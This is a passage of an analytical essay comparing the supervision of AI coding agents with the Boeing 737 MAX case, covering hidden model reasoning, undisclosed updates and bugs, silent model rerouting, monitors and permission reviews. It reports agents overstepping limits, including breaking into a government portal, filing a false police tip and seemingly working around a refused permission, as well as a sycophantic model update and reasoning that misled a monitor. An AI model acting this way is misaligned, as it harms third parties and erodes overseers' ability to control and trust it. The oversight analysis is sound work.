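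These comments show that some supervisors used a small piece of information to correct an agent early and with little effort, without needing to see inside the model. The comments come from people who cared enough to complain, so they do not show what most users want.

Cherny accepted part of the criticism. Anthropic had changed Claude Code's existing "verbose mode" to show file names, and kept the other detail it used to include behind the shortcut. Many users did not realise that the mode had changed, and Cherny agreed that the company should probably have renamed it. After a further change, listed in the changelog on February 17, the display again showed the current file or search term beneath the summary line while the agent was reading or searching.

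Claude Code still recorded the file names in logs on the user's own computer. Sawers reports that one programmer built a free tool, claude-devtools, that reads these logs as the agent works and displays every file the agent opens. A supervisor with the right skills could therefore recover the file names, but only if they knew that the default display left them out.

Anthropic's reason resembles the one Boeing's chief executive gave for leaving MCAS out of the manual, which was that more information is not always more useful. It is a better reason in Anthropic's case, because an agent that runs for hours produces more output than anyone could follow, whereas the manual would have needed only a short passage on MCAS. Users could also see at once that information was missing, and they got some of it back within weeks. Pilots could not object to an omission they did not know about. But the dispute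 also shows that the company that makes the harness controls much of what a supervisor sees and can change it for everyone in a routine update. Cherny wrote that the team might be able to hide more as models improve, though he did not think the models were good enough yet.

Claude Code showed users less of the model's reasoning in the same period. In April, bcherny explained that a setting dated February 12 hid the reasoning because most people did not look at it. Hiding it also saved time because another model no longer had to summarize it. Users could restore the summaries by changing a setting.

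In the February discussion, one user had already reported that the model often reasoned that it needed to look at several things to understand a problem, then did not look at them. He used to interrupt the model when he saw this, but could no longer do so with the reasoning hidden. An action log would have been a poor substitute because it does not record what an agent planned to do but didn't.

Stella Laurenzo, AMD's director of AI, made a broader complaint. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* reports that she analysed more than 6,800 coding sessions and found that Claude Code had become worse at complex work at about the time its reasoning stopped being displayed. Cherny replied that the setting affected only the display, not how much the model reasoned. Anthropic had made other changes in those months, including lowering the default level of effort,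 so the timing alone does not show what caused the decline. Customers could still use token counts to estimate how much the model was reasoning, but they could not tell whether its reasoning had become worse, so Laurenzo's team depended largely on Anthropic's explanation.

By May the financial press was covering the unease. Olson's Bloomberg column, *Anthropic's Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy* (2026), drew on conversations with people who had attended Claude Code workshops in London. Futurism's *Black Box AI* reported that these programmers had told her they were becoming concerned. Conversations with people from a few workshops cannot show how common the concern was, but these people were interested enough in the product to spend time learning to use it.

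### Why companies withhold raw reasoning

Developers have a commercial reason to hide a model's reasoning, because a rival could use it to train its own model. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and reasoning is especially valuable for this because it contains the steps towards an answer as well as the answer. OpenAI discards a customer's encrypted reasoning if the customer moves it to another organisation or a different family of models, and describes this as one of its "safeguards against distillation".

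Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of exploiting Claude in this way, according to Kiến Thức's *Anthropic bị tố bí mật cài mã theo dõi vào Claude Code*. The article is mainly about code in Claude Code that checked for signs of a link to Chinese AI laboratories, a countermeasure Anthropic had not told users about. Anthropic said the code was left over from an experiment to counter distillation and the resale of accounts.

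Fear of copying explains why a developer would not publish its models' reasoning, but it is a weaker reason for refusing a known customer that wants to investigate one incident. OpenAI already verifies some organisations before it sends them summaries of its models' reasoning. A developer could do something similar for raw reasoning and limit its use by contract. A determined rival could still pose as a customer, but it would get only a small amount of text from a single incident.

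Companies also cite safety, usually briefly. Anthropic says that summaries prevent "misuse", and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that users see only summaries "for safety". OpenAI gives a fuller explanation in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, its advice to organisations that run its open-weight models. Raw reasoning may contain harmful material, such as dangerous details that the model leaves out of its answer. It may also reveal things the deployer wants to keep from users, including its instructions to the model. A second model can block such material when it summarises the reasoning.

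This is a good reason to keep raw reasoning out of a public chatbot. But a deployer doesn't need protection from reading its own instructions, and an employee who supervises a coding agent is much less likely than an anonymous stranger to be looking for dangerous details. The harm would have to come from the few customers who would misuse the text, and the developer has to set one policy for both the customers it knows and those it doesn't.

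Another argument for hiding the reasoning from supervisors is that it helps keep the reasoning informative for the developer. If customers could read everything, they would complain about rude, confused or alarming passages. The developer would then be tempted to train the model to write more presentable reasoning, which carries the same risk as Anthropic's accidental scoring of reasoning.

The argument for withholding a model's reasoning is weakest where it assumes that showing the reasoning leads to training on it. Reading the reasoning does not change the model, and a developer could show it to customers while refusing to train on their reactions. It is uncertain whether a company under commercial pressure would keep to that. Supervisors who lose access to the reasoning also benefit only if the developer monitors it and tells them when it finds something.

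It is also unclear how much supervisors would gain from access to raw reasoning. They might not read it, and it could mislead them if they did, as Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor. The case for access is strongest after an incident, when an investigator has a specific question and time to read closely.

### What open-weight models add

An organisation that uses an open-weight model can see much more. OpenAI withholds the reasoning of its hosted models but provides the raw reasoning of its gpt-oss models, which it says is meant for "analysis and safety research" by those who run them. OpenAI could hardly have hidden this reasoning, because anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computers and read whatever it writes.

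The deployer's access depends on where it runs the model. Many deployers would rent an open-weight model from a hosting company. OpenAI asks such hosts to return the model's raw reasoning with the answer unless the customer excludes it. This lets the deployer read the reasoning, but to record activations it has to run the model itself or persuade the host to record them.

Running a large model takes expensive equipment. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at one byte each, needs about 100 gigabytes of memory for the weights alone, far more than an ordinary office computer has. Recording activations adds to this. If a model has 60 layers, which process the text one after another, and each layer produces 6,000 values per token, the model produces 360,000 values per token, or 7.2 billion in a session of 20,000 tokens. A deployer would probably record only selected layers or moments, and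 would need some idea of which ones to choose.

A deployer would also need people who can interpret the numbers. Researchers share methods for this, so a technically strong deployer could build its own tool like Anthropic's template lens. A firm that uses an agent to answer customers or keep its accounts is unlikely to employ anyone who could do so.

A deployer of an open-weight model can replay an incident without the restrictions that Anthropic and OpenAI impose. The deployer can change an old tool result, keep or rewrite the reasoning that followed, and run the model a thousand times from that point. Replaying an incident takes programming skill but little knowledge of interpretability. Replay may be the most practical advantage of having the weights, since replays contributed more than activations to Anthropic's investigation.

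A deployer that has the weights may still not know what data the developer trained the model on, which behaviour the training rewarded, or what the developer found in unpublished tests. Unlike the teams that found the planted flaw, it has no training data to search. Unless it pays for further training, it also has no second version of the model to compare with the first, which Anthropic had for Mythos 5.

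A single deployer also sees too few sessions to notice rare faults. If an agent does something destructive in one session out of 100,000, a deployer that runs 1,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A developer with 10 million sessions on its own computers could expect to find about 100 cases, provided that it was allowed to look for them and did. Each organisation that runs an open-weight model keeps its own records, so nobody automatically collects them all. Having the weights makes it easier for a deployer to investigate a fault that has already appeared in its own sessions, but does little to warn it about one that has appeared only elsewhere.

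A supervisor may not see any more of an agent's reasoning when the model is open-weight. OpenAI tells deployers to show end users a summary instead of the raw reasoning, as it does in its own products. That advice is about chat services, and an employee who has to approve an agent's actions has a better claim to the full text than a member of the public. The deployer can show the employee the raw reasoning, but it then has to choose how much to put on the screen, as Anthropic did with the file names.

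## Changes and faults that supervisors were not told about

Supervisors learn an agent's weaknesses by working with it, and an update can suddenly introduce a new one. They may not hear about it because the developer doesn't know it exists, knows but doesn't disclose it, or has disclosed it somewhere supervisors rarely look.

Boeing did not know at first that the AOA Disagree alert was missing from most MAX aircraft, and once it knew, it told neither airlines nor pilots. It also described MCAS on two slides that never reached Southwest's pilots. Better testing can uncover faults that a developer doesn't know about, but it can't make the developer disclose them, and even a candid disclosure does little good if nobody reads it.

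### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful, repetitive and worse at difficult work. On April 23, Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes in its own software. The changes affected Claude Code, the related product Claude Cowork, and Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, but not the API, so customers who had built their own harness directly on the API were unaffected.

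| Change | In force | Effect | What Anthropic told users at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort, from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 (34 days) | The model reasoned less before acting | A message in the program explained why |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 (15 days) | A bug kept deleting the model's reasoning | Nothing about the bug, which it had not found |
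| An instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 (4 days) | Scores on one later test fell by 3% | The postmortem mentions no notice |

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model has access to the reasons for its previous edits. Anthropic's servers also keep recent text in a cache, a temporary store that reduces the computation needed to process the text again. The servers remove this text after a period of inactivity, so resuming an old session used up more of a customer's allowance. To reduce this usage, Anthropic meant to delete the older reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, and then go back to keeping the reasoning as usual.

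Because of the bug, Claude Code deleted the reasoning again at every later turn and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost even its reasoning from the current turn. Anthropic wrote that the agent kept working "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing".

Suppose a programmer came back from a long lunch and asked the agent to tidy up a project. The agent might decide to keep one old file because another program needed it. A few turns later that reasoning would be gone, and the agent might delete the file. The programmer would see a strange deletion in the action log, but no sign that the agent's reason for keeping the file had been erased.

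Users could see the symptoms. The agent repeated itself and chose odd tools, and their usage allowances ran out faster than they expected. Anthropic thinks the bug also caused the faster usage, because each deletion changed the conversation and made the cached copy useless.

Some users routinely worked in the sessions that Anthropic called a "corner case". In a note on the postmortem, Willison (2026) wrote that he had 11 such sessions open and probably spent more time in them than in new ones. Anthropic's tests had missed a situation that this expert user met every day. It is hard to say how many people the bug reached, because Willison is an unusually heavy user and a separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions.

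The faulty code had passed human and automated review, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and many employees were using a different version of Claude Code from the one customers had. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It said that users who reported problems or posted reproducible examples had made the fixes possible. Although the company could read the code, the weights and the raw reasoning, it still depended on customers to tell it that something was wrong, and they could read little of this.

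Later tools may catch more faults. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic gave it the faulty change and all the related code, but Claude Opus 4.6 did not.

### What users heard, and when

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company's first public account implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The company then attributed the problems to changes it had made for users' benefit, and said that it had listed these in its public changelog. On April 23, it published its full explanation and reset every subscriber's usage limits.

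Some users told Nolan or wrote online that they felt "gaslit". Dave Kennedy runs the security company TrustedSec, and his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. He welcomed the explanation but called a month's wait "crummy". Anthropic denied that it had lacked transparency and pointed to the postmortem.

Anthropic announced the lower default effort inside the program, where supervisors would see it, and later added notices at startup and a more visible control. Most users stayed on the new default anyway. Anthropic had told them about the change but had itself underestimated the setting's drawbacks, because in its tests the results were only slightly worse and the waits were much shorter.

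Until Anthropic found the bug, this was a clear case of a developer not knowing about a fault. Anthropic shipped the fix on April 10 and published its explanation 13 days later. During those 13 days, people were presumably still relying on code that the agent had written while the bug was active, and some might have checked that code again if they had known about the bug.

Anthropic had a similar problem the year before. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. Then, too, Anthropic found early complaints hard to tell apart from normal variation. This difficulty is probably inherent in language models, because their output varies even when nothing is broken. The supervisor who meets a fault and the developer who reads the complaint can both mistake it for chance.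 The 2026 changes also reached different groups of users on different dates, so two colleagues who gave the same instruction on the same day could have had quite different results.

### An update that flattered people

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and chose not to announce the change. The update made the model excessively agreeable. It praised users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. GPT-4o was answering questions in ChatGPT, not working as an agent, but users still had to judge its output, and its agreeableness made that harder.

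OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. Among other changes, OpenAI had begun to reward the model during training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Its release process had no test for flattery. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but it did well on standard tests and users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company expected the change to be subtle and gave little detail in its release notes.

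A trial like this is a poor way to detect flattery, because people who enjoy flattery will rate it highly. The testers' doubts were also much vaguer than the warning Boeing had from its 2012 simulator test.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later promised to announce even small updates and to list their known limitations.

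### Requests that went to another model

A supervisor may also be working with a different model from the one they chose. In September 2025, OpenAI tested a system in ChatGPT that sent individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked", which helps only people who already suspect a switch. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn the system off or easily tell when it had switched models.

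The same thing happened with a coding agent in February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI classed as having high cybersecurity capability, so OpenAI used classifiers to detect suspicious activity and rerouted that traffic to the older GPT-5.2. It explained this on a web page, *Cyber Safety*, and acknowledged that legitimate work could also be rerouted. But at that point it notified users of rerouting only in an early test version of its command-line tool, and planned to add notices to its other products within days.

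*GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a Hacker News post, describes how a subscriber's agent suddenly became much slower and felt different one afternoon. He turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 named in the response. OpenAI had disclosed the rerouting in general but had not told him that it was affecting him. He could still confirm his suspicion with a record on his own computer, whereas the MAX pilots had no comparable way to check in flight. However, a supervisor who had not noticed a change would have had no reason to check the logs.

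### A hidden limit on page after page of safety disclosures

The closest parallel to MCAS was an Anthropic policy that lasted about a day. On June 9, 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card. In one paragraph of the card, Anthropic said it would limit the model's usefulness for certain work on building advanced AI, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train large models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording, which said that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

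Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answers worse. It planned to alter the user's request, adjust a small number of weights, or use steering vectors, which change a model's activations while it runs and which Anthropic's researchers also use to study models. The company's access to the internals would have let it weaken the product in a way customers could not see.

Anthropic expected the limit to affect about three requests in 10,000, from fewer than one organisation in 1,000. It had reasons to set a limit, since it was worried about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar dangers with weaker safeguards, and its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models. The most likely reason for hiding the limit is that people don't try to get around a block they haven't noticed, which is also why banks keep quiet about their fraud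 checks. But an honest customer whose request was flagged by mistake would have received bad advice and assumed it was the best the model could do.

Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics included both opponents of Anthropic's closed approach and AI safety experts who usually agree with it. Anthropic apologised the next day, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the limit visible. It revised the system card on June 11.

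A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) that flagged requests would now fall back openly to Claude Opus 4.8. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* describes the hidden version as a switch to a weaker model too, but the original card had ruled out such a switch. The difference matters to a supervisor because a switch can leave another model's name in the log, as it did for the Codex subscriber, whereas a deliberately weakened answer from the same model looks like an ordinary bad answer.

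When an agent is doing the work, a switch to another model can confuse the supervisor even if it is visible. According to Anthropic's help page, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the supervisor never typed or saw can trigger a block. Automatic switching is on by default.

Few supervisors can have read the paragraph in the system card, but the disclosure worked because a handful of readers found it and told everyone else. Outsiders could not search the documents in which Boeing told regulators and at least one customer about MCAS. Publication lets supervisors benefit from other people's reading, but it may work less well for duller faults. A secret limit on AI research was bound to anger AI researchers, the people most likely to read a system card. A model that misreports its test results could affect far more supervisors, yet a paragraph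 about it might attract no attention.

### Outsiders who heard late

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 raise a separate question because the people who were not told were not supervising an agent. During the developers' own tests, agents affected systems that belonged to others.

Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a government portal that holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and was running it without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

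Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. On September 10 it emailed the agency responsible, at an address for tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and did not see the email until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

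ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that the company told journalists it had spent the weeks before the email "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, but the agency confirmed the weakness in its portal within five days of the email and could have started a month earlier. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

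On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but did not forbid submitting forms. The tip was marked as spam, and *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reported that it never reached the police.

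Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police department called the delay of more than two months unacceptable.

In both cases, most of the delay came before the developer knew what had happened. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the breach to the email, and OpenAI was unaware of the breach for up to 55 of them. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and nine more to report it. If both companies had reported on the day of discovery, Australia would have been notified about four weeks sooner and Philadelphia only nine days sooner. Someone would have had to read the transcripts earlier to avoid the rest of the delay, as with the evaluation incidents that Anthropic found in July.

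### How far the comparison with Boeing goes

Boeing's silence was far more harmful than any of the incidents above. The MAX crashes killed people, but none of these incidents is known to have done so, including the few days when the flattering version of GPT-4o was in use. Most of them wasted people's time or money or made their work worse.

AI developers also corrected their faults much faster than Boeing did. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, and Anthropic dropped the hidden limit on Fable 5 about a day after announcing it. Boeing planned to leave the AOA Disagree alert unrepaired for about three years after noticing the fault. The slow part for AI developers is noticing a problem and accepting that it is real.

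The developers deserve some credit for candour as well. Much of what is known about the Claude Code bug and the GPT-4o update comes from the companies that caused them, whereas Boeing's internal messages became public largely because investigators obtained them. But the published cases leave out any faults that companies have kept quiet, and nobody can tell from them how many there are. OpenAI confirmed that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026). Unnamed employees had said they had known about the agents' activity for weeks.

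Supervisors of agents are worse off than pilots in that the system they supervise changes more often. An aircraft rarely changes between flights, and MCAS behaved the same way in March 2019 as it had in October 2018. Anthropic introduced or reversed one of its three changes to Claude Code on six dates between March 4 and April 20, and on one of those dates it also released a new model. A person who had spent months learning when to trust the agent could not be sure that what they had learned still applied.

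Unannounced repairs cause some of the same trouble. A team that had learned to remind a forgetful agent of its reasons would have found the reminders unnecessary after April 10, but would not have known why for another 13 days.

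## Whether knowing more helps the person in charge

A warning about a fault helps a supervisor only if they can use it when the fault appears. The 737 MAX case is a rough test of this because three crews faced the same fault, two before Boeing told pilots about it and one four months afterwards.

### Three crews and one fault

On each flight, a bad angle-of-attack sensor led MCAS to push the nose down soon after takeoff.

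| | Lion Air 43 (October 28, 2018) | Lion Air 610 (October 29, 2018) | Ethiopian 302 (March 10, 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the pilots knew about the fault | Almost certainly nothing | Almost certainly nothing | They had Boeing's instructions, but may not have known them well |
| Use of the switches on the control wheel | Countered several movements | Countered more than 20 movements, the last few only partly | Used them very little |
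| Power to the stabilizer's motor | Cut it, restored it briefly, then left it off | Never cut it | Cut it, then restored it |
| Outcome | Landed in Jakarta | Crashed | Crashed |

The Ethiopian pilots had received the most information, but the crew that landed safely on October 28 had not been told about MCAS. Three flights can't show much about the effect of information in general, because the crews also differed in other ways. The October 28 crew, for example, had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit who could watch the instruments while the other two flew.

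Of the three flights, flight 610 offers the best evidence that knowing what triggers a behaviour can help. According to Indonesia's investigators, the pilots extended the flaps shortly after MCAS first activated, and it stopped. MCAS worked only with the flaps fully up, but the pilots had no way of knowing that. When they retracted the flaps again, MCAS resumed and continued for the rest of the flight. A single sentence about when MCAS activated might have persuaded them to leave the flaps out.

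The investigators also found that the captain on October 28 reported the airspeed and altitude warnings after landing. He did not report that the control column had shaken continuously, or that his crew had cut the power to the stabilizer's motor. The next crew took over the aircraft without learning what had gone wrong or what had stopped it.

### What Boeing told pilots after the first crash

Boeing and the FAA issued three notices in five days. Boeing's bulletin of November 6 described what a pilot would notice. If a sensor gave a false reading while the pilots were flying by hand, the stabilizer could move nose-down repeatedly. The switches on the control wheel would stop each movement, but another could begin five seconds later. The bulletin also listed the other warnings a bad sensor might set off.

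It then told crews to counter the movement with the switches, cut the power to the motor if necessary, and move the stabilizer by hand with a wheel, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. If they cut the power, they were to leave it off for the rest of the flight.

The FAA's emergency airworthiness directive of November 7 ordered airlines to add these instructions to their flight manuals. Neither document mentioned MCAS. Boeing named it in a message to airlines on November 10, explaining its purpose and that it operated only in manual flight with the flaps up. Pilots therefore got the procedure first, and learned a few days later that MCAS existed and what triggered it, if their airline passed the message on.

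Ethiopia's regulator was among those that ordered airlines to give pilots the instructions, though it did not require formal training. Ethiopian Airlines sent them out through Logipad, software that stored its pilots' documents but could not test whether pilots had understood them. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, helped with the Ethiopian investigation and criticised the airline for relying on Logipad alone, according to AIN's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023).

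Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau concluded that the two pilots were aware of the instructions, but this doesn't show that they remembered the steps. It is also unclear whether they had read Boeing's explanation of MCAS as well as the procedure.

### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

The investigators agree that MCAS was central to the second crash. The EAIB gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down movements that the pilots had not commanded, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. All ten contributing factors the EAIB listed concern the design of MCAS or Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond.

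The NTSB thought this account was incomplete. In comments that Aviation Week quotes, it argued that following the existing procedures "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane". In January 2023, it also called the EAIB's finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading (NTSB, 2023). The BEA took a similar view of the crew's performance in *Safety Investigation into the Accident to the Boeing 737 Registered ET-AVJ* (2023), and asked for more analysis of what the pilots did before MCAS first activated. The BEA is a French agency, and France is home to Boeing's main competitor, so it probably had less reason than the NTSB to defend an American manufacturer.

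The BEA focused on a 75-second period that began when the control column started to shake, falsely warning of a stall. According to the BEA, the pilots should then have followed a procedure from memory that included switching off the autopilot and the automatic throttle. Instead they tried several times to use the autopilot and left the engines at takeoff power for the whole flight. The aircraft kept gaining speed. After they cut the power to the stabilizer's motor, as the November instructions allowed, they couldn't turn the wheel by hand because the force of the air on the stabilizer was too great. They then restored the power, which the instructions prohibited.

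Before cutting power to the stabilizer motor, the pilots could have used the switches on the control wheel to bring the stabilizer back towards its normal position. The NTSB noted that they had used these switches very little. It wanted the EAIB to examine whether airlines taught pilots how much harder the manual trim wheel is to turn at high speed.

The EAIB attributed the crew's departures from the procedures to stress. It argued that a very unusual situation can cause "a total loss of understanding", and that the shaking column and contradictory signals had disrupted the two pilots' coordination. The NTSB objected that the EAIB had changed the transcript of the cockpit recording on its own and removed statements relevant to the crew's performance. This makes the EAIB's account of what the pilots understood hard to assess.

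The agencies also disagree about whether two messages appeared, one for conflicting airspeeds and one for conflicting altitudes. The flight recorder does not store these messages. The EAIB says the pilots never received them, while the NTSB and the BEA say the conditions for both were met and nothing suggests that the displays malfunctioned. Even if the messages appeared, they did not help the crew. The pilots did not mention either one, and the BEA thinks they most probably never saw them.

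On both accounts, having the instructions was not enough to save the aircraft. Still, the notices may well be why the Ethiopian pilots cut the power to the motor, which the crew of flight 610 never did. The Ethiopian pilots had only read the information and had not practiced in a simulator. Their case fits Endsley's view, in her testimony to Congress nine months later, that a written description is no substitute for practice.

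### One sensor and many warnings

Even a pilot who knew all about MCAS would first have had to realise that it was the problem. EAIB's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022) lists the effects a false angle-of-attack reading can have in the cockpit. One pilot's display may show the wrong airspeed and altitude, and the control column may shake only on that side. The autopilot may disconnect, with a light and a sound. A warning light may come on for the system that controls how heavy the column feels, and the crew may get warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind.

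The AOA Disagree alert did not appear on the Ethiopian aircraft because Ethiopian Airlines had not chosen the optional dial it depended on. The alert might not have made much difference on its own. At the time, its procedure listed possible errors in airspeed and altitude but no actions for pilots to take. Boeing changed the procedure before the MAX returned to service in 2020, and crews now follow it to the checklist for unreliable airspeed. That checklist would have helped on the Ethiopian flight if it had led the pilots to switch off the automatic throttle early.

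The NTSB (2019) found that Boeing's simulator tests left out the combination of warnings that a false reading produced. In September 2019, it sent the FAA seven recommendations on how safety assessments should account for several alerts occurring together.

This makes the list of warnings in the November 6 bulletin more useful than it may look. A pilot who knows that one bad sensor can cause all of them can respond to a single fault instead of five or six. A pilot who knows only that the aircraft has a function called MCAS still has to connect it with a shaking control column and a wrong airspeed reading.

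### How well supervisors understand their agents

People who supervise agents usually know that the agent can make mistakes, so they start with an advantage over the Lion Air pilots. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they use this knowledge, first interviewing 18 people who work with agents such as Claude Code and Codex and then surveying 115.

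In the survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood how their agent behaved. But 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was really doing what it claimed to be doing, so at least 41 people gave both answers. The interviews help explain the overlap. One practitioner said he understood only the agent's output and whatever else he could observe. Someone could honestly claim to understand an agent fully in this sense without knowing why it did anything. The interviewees were also less confident than the survey respondents, and almost half described their understanding as partial or nonexistent.

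About 74% of respondents said they reviewed the agent's changes by hand, and 67.0% said they looked at its reasoning, its logs or the steps it had taken. The survey combined these last three in one answer, so it does not show which of them people found useful. It also does not show how often they looked or whether they caught anything. In answer to another question, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped the reasoning because they were tired, were short of time or had too much to read.

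Of the 107 people who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, about a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved them by default. Yet 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. Selective reading could explain the difference, as 76.6% said they took more care over requests to write or delete files or to gain wider privileges. This is a sensible use of limited attention if risky requests are easy to recognise. However, a third admitted they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher.

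One interviewee was debugging with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. He refused several requests, and after a while the agent stopped asking but kept working. He could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around his refusal. Closer reading could not have solved this problem, because he needed a clear record of what the agent had done next. When asked what would help, 57.9% of respondents also chose lasting records or audit logs, while 47.7% chose greater transparency about the agent's activity.

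All these figures are self-reported, and the researchers recruited participants partly through their professional contacts and online communities interested in agents. People who volunteer for a survey about permissions probably think about permissions more than most people do.

### What people approve

Records of actual decisions are less encouraging. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and the company later reported 97%. Anthropic also found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or set the program to stop requesting permission for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

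In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software each supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the person had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Because Yan knew which requests people should have refused, the experiment could measure how well they judged them.

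Everyone could read the same plain description of each action, with the data, recipient or amount involved. Yan varied how they made their decisions.

| How people decided | Number of people | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused all 18 actions | 34 | 60% |
| Decided only on the 10 actions that a model passed to them | 44 | 54% |
| Set rules in advance for four types of action | 35 | 40% |

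People in the first group knew exactly what the assistant was about to do and still allowed about 40% of the actions they had not requested. That figure overstates their carelessness, because one of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Of the 34 people in the group, 30 approved it. Excluding that call, the group allowed about a third of the unrequested actions.

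The second group's result is more surprising because the model sent these people all seven unrequested actions and only three others. Most of the requests they saw therefore deserved a refusal, yet they did no better than those who saw all 18. But each action was described in the same words as before, and nothing in the request indicated when an action went beyond the person's instructions, so people could not know that the model had singled it out for that reason.

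People in the third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and when asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions they had not requested. Yan's comparison of this group with the first is reasonably solid, but the difference from the second may be due to chance. Yan recruited some of the third group later, so the assignment was not entirely random.

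Even the third group did far better than the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, few of whom refused a dangerous command. Plain descriptions may partly explain this, since a person can judge "permanently delete an old work timesheet" without being able to read code. However, people who rarely see a problem tend to stop looking for it, and Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many routine ones. Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested.

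Mitchell and colleagues trace this problem with automation to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, and the less prepared they are when it fails. Earlier research on whether explanations help is mixed. In one study cited by Dhanorkar and colleagues, people made better decisions when they learned how a different input would have changed an AI system's answer. In another, people relied on AI less heavily when it expressed uncertainty. But Dhanorkar and colleagues also cite researchers who warn that people can misread explanations, and that more information may just give them more to process.

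### A reviewer that did better with less

Anthropic found that the model that checks actions in Claude Code's auto mode performed worse when it was given the agent's messages and tool results. The model now receives only what the user wrote and the exact actions the agent proposes. Anthropic's tests compared different kinds of information directly, but the reviewer was a program rather than a person.

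Anthropic suggests two reasons why hiding an agent's account of its own work might help a reviewer. A shorter record is easier to read, and the agent's account can be persuasive when it is wrong. For example, an agent might write that an action is safe because the user had already agreed to something like it. Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages, so that the reviewer saw only the actions. The reviewer then missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

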